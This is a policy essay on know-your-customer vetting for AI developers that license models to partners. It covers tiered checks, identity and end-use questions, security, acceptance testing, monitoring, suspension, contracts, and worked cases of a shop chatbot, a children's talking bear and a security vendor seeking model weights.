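A developer should run light, automated checks on most partners and save its reviewers' time for the few that could do serious or lasting harm. There is no standard procedure. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, but no title in its *Publications* mentions customer vetting. A developer can still put together a procedure from official guidance, proposals for related industries and the record of past failures.

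In an early proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) argued that the US government should require cloud companies to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a leading AI model. The cloud company would verify the customer and its owners, ask what the computing power was for, watch for changes in use and report high-risk customers to the government. The proposal covers training new models, so a developer has to adapt it for partners that want access to an existing one.

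Two sets of voluntary guidance are more relevant. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a January 2025 draft from NIST, the US standards agency, covers deliberate misuse but not accidents. The OECD's due-diligence guidance for AI companies (2026) covers both, but in more general terms.

### How closely to check

How thoroughly a developer vets a partner should depend on what the model can do, how much control the partner gets over it, and who will use the product.

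| | Light check | Closer check | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model on general sale with its usual safeguards | Some safeguards loosened | Dangerous skills unlocked, such as writing working cyberattacks |
| Form of access | Wrapper | Hosted fine-tuning | Licensed weights |
| End users | The partner's staff, or adults doing everyday tasks | Children, people in distress, or people whose job, credit or care depends on the product | Not needed because of end users alone |

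A partner gets the strictest check that applies to it in any row.

NIST suggests a similar scale for models with chemical and biological skills. Basic identity verification and monitoring may be enough for skills with many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse. For skills that could enable serious harm, the developer might also verify that the user belongs to a real institution.

The second row depends on whether the developer can undo a mistake. Egan and Heim point out that nobody can take back an exported chip, whereas a cloud company can cut off rented computing power at any time. Similarly, a developer can't take back licensed weights but can cut off a wrapper's access to its model. For the third row, the OECD lists uses that existing frameworks treat as potentially high-risk, including companionship for minors, mental health advice, sorting job applications and credit scoring.

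Using the strictest row is a judgement call. A developer could instead add up points across the rows, but then a partner with harmless customers might get licensed weights after only a light check, and a thief could still steal them. The rule is too strict in one case, when a model adds little to what anyone can already download. Licensing its weights then adds little danger, so a closer check is enough.

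A short questionnaire can determine the level of vetting each applicant needs. The OECD recommends this kind of escalation so that companies can flag high-risk sales without burdening low-risk ones. Suppose 100,000 companies apply, of which 4,900 need a closer check taking 10 hours and 100 need a full check taking 200 hours. Those checks would take 69,000 hours, or about a year's work for 40 reviewers. These figures are guesses, but a large developer could afford several times as many reviewers.

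### Identity, owners and end use

At every level, the developer should compare the company's name, address and registration number with an official register and screen the company against sanctions lists. Software can do most of this. An applicant that hasn't formed a company yet can show a personal identity document instead.

For a closer or full check, the developer should also identify the company's directors and owners. Egan and Heim take their definition of an owner from a US rule on company ownership, which covers anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. The 25% threshold determines whom the company must name. The developer uses a separate ownership test of its own to decide whether to refuse the company.

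In a full check, the developer should ask where the company's money comes from. Egan and Heim suggest that a customer whose funding is unclear might have to explain it or lose access.

Every applicant should then answer four questions about end use, and certify the answers:

- What will the product do?
- Who will use it, and will any of them be children?
- Will other companies get access through yours?
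- How many requests do you expect each month?

Egan and Heim concede that a cloud company can find it hard to verify what customers say about their plans, partly because it promises them privacy. A developer has the same difficulty, so a partner's answers are mainly useful later, when the developer can compare them with the partner's traffic. The expected number of requests is the easiest answer to compare.

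For closer and full checks, a reviewer should look up the applicant's record, which could include searching for fines, lawsuits and earlier bans. In an OECD example, a company sells software for monitoring workers to an employer with a bad record, which uses it to find and dismiss people who are organising a union. The seller has contributed to the harm, partly because the buyer's record made the harm more likely. But if a university gets the same software for a study and then secretly monitors its own staff, the seller hasn't contributed, because the customer wasn't foreseeably high-risk.

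A red flag should lead to a question from a reviewer, not an automatic refusal, since most flagged applicants are likely to be honest.

### Competence and security

Few developers ask ordinary partners whether they can build a safe product, although FoloToy's bear failed for this reason. In a closer or full check, the partner should show the developer its instructions to the model, its filters and its test results, and name the person who reads complaints. It should then demonstrate the product on a live call in which the reviewer chooses the inputs, so that it can't rehearse as applicants could when OpenAI accepted videos. The partner should also confirm each of the developer's written assumptions about how people will use the model.

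An honest applicant that does badly should get help and a second attempt. The OECD recommends giving smaller customers guidance as specific to their use as possible. The Center for American Progress found in 2024 that developers had left responsible use out of their quick-start guides, so a small company could have built most of its product before finding the rules.

The reviewers should keep applicants' plans away from the developer's own product teams, because the developer may compete with the applicant.

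Security matters at every level because thieves and contractors have gained access to models through the accounts of real customers and suppliers. For a light check, the developer can set a spending limit and an alert for sudden surges. For a closer check, the partner should explain where it stores its keys, who can access them (including contractors) and how quickly it can replace one.

In a full check, an outside firm should try to break into the partner's systems. NIST suggests that developers protect their own weights by, for example, limiting which employees have access, requiring two people to act together, and blocking transfers of very large files. A partner that holds a copy of the weights needs the same protections.

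### The acceptance test

Partners that need only a light check can launch without a product test. For the others, the developer should test the finished product and, if the partner has trained the model further, compare the modified model with the original. The 3/n rule gives the number of trials without a failure needed to rule out a given failure rate.

NIST recommends a wider safety margin when the possible harm is more severe or less certain. A partner that wants to license a model's weights should therefore have to pass a harder test than one whose access the developer can switch off.

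### Monitoring and new checks

NIST suggests scanning traffic cheaply with software, then having people review what it flags. It also recommends testing the detection system periodically, for instance by having a team try to get misuse past it. The developer should compare each partner's traffic with its stated purpose and expected volume, and buy a few partners' products every year to test them as PIRG did.

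The Center for American Progress argues that users should be able to report problems to the developer as well as the partner, because a partner that is breaking the rules has no incentive to pass complaints on. A partner could link to the developer's report form in its product.

Some changes should lead to a new check before the next scheduled one.

| What changes | What the developer checks again |
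|---|---|
| Someone new controls the partner or owns at least 25% of it | Identity and owners |
| The partner launches a new product, enters a new country or serves a new group of users | End use, and whether the level of checking still fits |
| The partner retrains the model, or anyone changes the model version or filters | The acceptance test |
| Traffic is far above the forecast or doesn't fit the stated purpose | End use and security |
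| Someone reports a serious failure | Whatever failed, in all the partner's products |

Most of these events resemble items on the OECD's list of significant changes or the changes in use that Egan and Heim want cloud companies to watch for. Egan and Heim also warn about what bankers call structuring. When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split their cash into smaller transactions. A partner could similarly split its traffic between accounts, so the developer should add up the traffic of accounts that share owners, addresses or payment details.

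The developer might also repeat full checks every year and closer checks every two years. No evidence supports these particular intervals.

### Suspension and appeal

The OECD recommends deciding before launch who will respond to an incident, what authority they have and which decisions software will make. If a key is stolen, software can cancel it at once and leave the account open. A careless partner should normally get a written warning and a deadline, unless its product is putting people in danger. If there is good evidence of deliberate, serious misuse, the developer should suspend the partner immediately and explain afterwards.

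A suspension should cover only the product that failed, unless the partner lied or its other products have the same fault. If the partner appeals, someone who works outside sales and didn't make the original decision should hear the appeal. They should hear it within two working days if the partner has customers who depend on the product. The developer should reopen a final decision if it later discovers that its own system was at fault.

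A banned partner may go to another developer, so the developer that banned it should share its evidence with others and let them decide for themselves. A common blacklist would spread any mistake to every developer that used it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange information about threats to their models, which may include information about potential threat actors, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. Egan and Heim caution that US competition law may restrict what rival cloud companies can tell each other, and AI developers may face the same restriction.

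### When a cloud provider stands in between

The company that signs the contract with the partner is best placed to establish who the partner is, while the developer should make the decisions that depend on knowing the model. OpenAI's Daybreak programme already divides the work roughly this way on Amazon Bedrock.

| Step | Cloud provider | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and owners | Checks them and keeps the records | Sets the standard |
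| End use | Collects the answers and passes them on | Sets the level of checking and reviews the riskier cases |
| Competence | Puts the partner in touch with the developer | Reviews the product |
| Security | Watches for unusual logins and stolen keys | Sets the requirements, and approves the evidence in a full check |
| Acceptance test | Runs the developer's tests on altered models that it hosts | Writes the tests, sets the pass mark and tests finished products |
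| Contract | Signs it with the partner | Writes the terms on model use |
| Monitoring | Scans the traffic and reports likely violations | Looks for patterns across cloud providers |
| New checks | Reports changes to the account | Decides what to check again |
| Suspension and appeal | Cuts off access within an agreed time | Orders the suspension and hears appeals about its own rules |

NIST recommends that developers ask their distribution channels to monitor for misuse and share what they learn. A cloud provider can do this without handing over customers' conversations by reporting only which account probably broke which rule. The developer would then have to trust the provider's scanning, so the developer should have outsiders send test applications and test traffic through the service.

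The cloud provider also earns money from each customer it admits. The OECD suggests training sales partners, writing responsible conduct into their contracts and considering it when setting their incentives. A cloud provider could pay its sales staff the same bonus whether or not the reviewers approve a doubtful customer.

### What the contract can and can't do

| Term | What the partner agrees to | Main weakness |
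|---|---|---|
| Flow-down clause | Impose the developer's rules on its own customers | The developer relies on the partner to enforce them |
| Audit rights | Let the developer or an outside auditor inspect records, products and any weights | The partner can hide a second copy or product |
| Incident reports | Report serious harm or stolen access by a deadline | A partner that fears suspension may keep quiet |
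| Notice of changes | Tell the developer before its ownership or the product's use changes | A dishonest partner won't do it |
| Indemnity | Cover the developer's losses if the partner breaks the rules | The partner may have no money |
| Return or deletion | Give up the weights when the licence ends | Nobody can prove that no copy remains |

A flow-down clause works better if it requires something specific. For example, a company that sells AI homework tutors could require each school to name someone who can identify a pupil from a login number when the developer asks about a dangerous request. The clause doesn't relieve the developer of its own duties. The OECD says each company should do its part and not shift its responsibility to others.

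The contract needs separate clauses for information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats these as separate tools and warns that combining them can produce rules too broad to act on or too narrow for useful oversight. A contract could require the partner to report serious incidents within 24 hours, which would leave the developer time to meet New York's 72-hour deadline. Other clauses could invite the partner to share suspicious patterns without penalty and specify who switches off what in an emergency. To encourage reporting, the developer could promise that a partner that promptly reports its own mistake will keep its access while it fixes the problem, unless people are in danger.

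Indemnities are worth little without insurance, so a partner with a risky product should have to show that it is insured, as Ford's limousine builders must.

A deletion clause should cover backups, fine-tuned versions and any model the partner has trained on the original's outputs. Otherwise the partner could delete the file it received and keep a slightly altered copy. A senior manager at the partner can sign a statement that it has deleted everything, which gives the developer grounds to sue if a copy turns up.

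### A shop's customer-service chatbot

Suppose a garden-furniture shop with 12 employees wants a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries and returns. The shop will use an unaltered model with the usual safeguards, and its customers are adults, so the developer needs to do only a light check.

The shop gives its registration number and answers the four questions about end use. It expects 2,000 requests a month and won't pass access on to anyone. Software finds the shop in the company register and no match on the sanctions lists. The developer approves it within minutes, sets a spending limit and sends it a short safety guide. The guide might suggest letting customers choose "delivery" or "returns" from a menu, because the Center for American Progress points out that fixed choices leave less room for abuse than an open text box.

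If the shop's account suddenly sends 200,000 requests in a week, mostly about writing software, its key has most likely been stolen. The developer should cancel the key, phone the shop and issue a new key. It would close the account if it found the shop was reselling access or had a sanctioned owner.

Requiring a passport from every applicant would make fake companies harder to set up in bulk, but thousands of honest companies would have to hand over documents, and someone with a stolen API key would still get access. Questions about end use are worth keeping, though most developers have dropped them, because they take about a minute to answer and give the developer a list of applicants who say they are building for children.

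### A talking bear

An eight-person company wants to sell a talking bear for children aged four to eight. It too will use an unaltered model, but it needs a closer check because its users are children. Google's current terms would prohibit the product.

The reviewer asks how long a child can talk to the bear, what happens when the speech recognition gets a word wrong, and who will answer a parent's complaint on Christmas Day. The company must send two bears, the bear's full instructions, its filter settings, test results with children's speech, and proof of insurance. It must also show that the bear can still play recorded stories if the developer suspends access to the model.

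The developer then holds 3,000 test conversations, including 300 that last an hour. Suppose the bear never says anything sexual and never tells the tester where to find something dangerous. By the 3/n rule, this rules out failure rates above about 0.1% overall and about 1% in long conversations. But if the company sold 50,000 bears and each had one conversation a day, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 50 serious failures every day.

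The developer should therefore approve only 500 bears at first, for families that agree to let software scan the conversations. After 60 days without a failure, the bears would have had 30,000 conversations, which would lower the limit to about 0.01%, or five failures a day among 50,000 bears. This limit is optimistic because the scan may miss failures and the conversations would all come from the same 500 children. The true rate could be far below the limit, but someone at the developer has to decide whether the evidence is enough for a full launch.

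One serious failure would stop sales until the company fixed the bear and passed a new test. If the company changed the filter without telling the developer, the developer would suspend the company's access.

Some campaigners would refuse the bear outright, and five possible failures a day is a reasonable argument for that. On the other hand, an eight-person company may not be able to afford all this. Williams and colleagues note that regulation can burden smaller companies disproportionately, and a private developer's requirements could do the same. The developer could pay for the tests itself, or accept results from an independent laboratory it has chosen.

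### A security vendor that wants the weights

A security company with 300 employees wants to license the weights of a restricted cyber model and fine-tune it on its clients' software. Its clients are mostly hospitals. The company needs a full check because of what the model can do and because the company would have the weights.

The reviewer should first ask why the company needs the weights. If its clients won't let their code leave their buildings, hosted fine-tuning may not meet its needs. If the company mainly wants lower costs or fewer refusals, it doesn't need its own copy.

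The company must identify its owners, directors and sources of funding, and describe its training data. It must explain how it confirms that a client owns a system or has permission to test it. It must also list the contractors who could access the model and let an outside firm test its network by attacking it. Suppose the company passes every check except the last, because the outside firm breaks into an employee's laptop and from there into a server where the company planned to store the weights.

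The developer should refuse to share the weights, probably even if the break-in had failed. The company may be honest, but a thief who copied the model would have a skilled attacker's tool that nobody could switch off. The developer can instead offer hosted fine-tuning once the company has secured its network. Only the company's trained staff would use the model, from registered network addresses, and the developer would test each new version for weakened refusals and new attack skills.

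The company would lose this access if it tested a system without the owner's permission, or if the company's new owner failed the developer's ownership test. The developer could also reconsider its refusal to share the weights once a downloadable model matched the one the company wanted, which might take only months. Refusing would then protect very little, and the company could reapply.

A critic at a hospital might find this too strict, because a hospital that can't send its code elsewhere can't use a hosted model, while criminals are unlikely to wait for permission. The developer could partly help such hospitals by licensing an older, weaker model. A stricter critic would also forbid the fine-tuning. The case for allowing it depends on the developer being able to test every version and switch off a bad one, so a vendor that won't accept those terms shouldn't get the model in any form.
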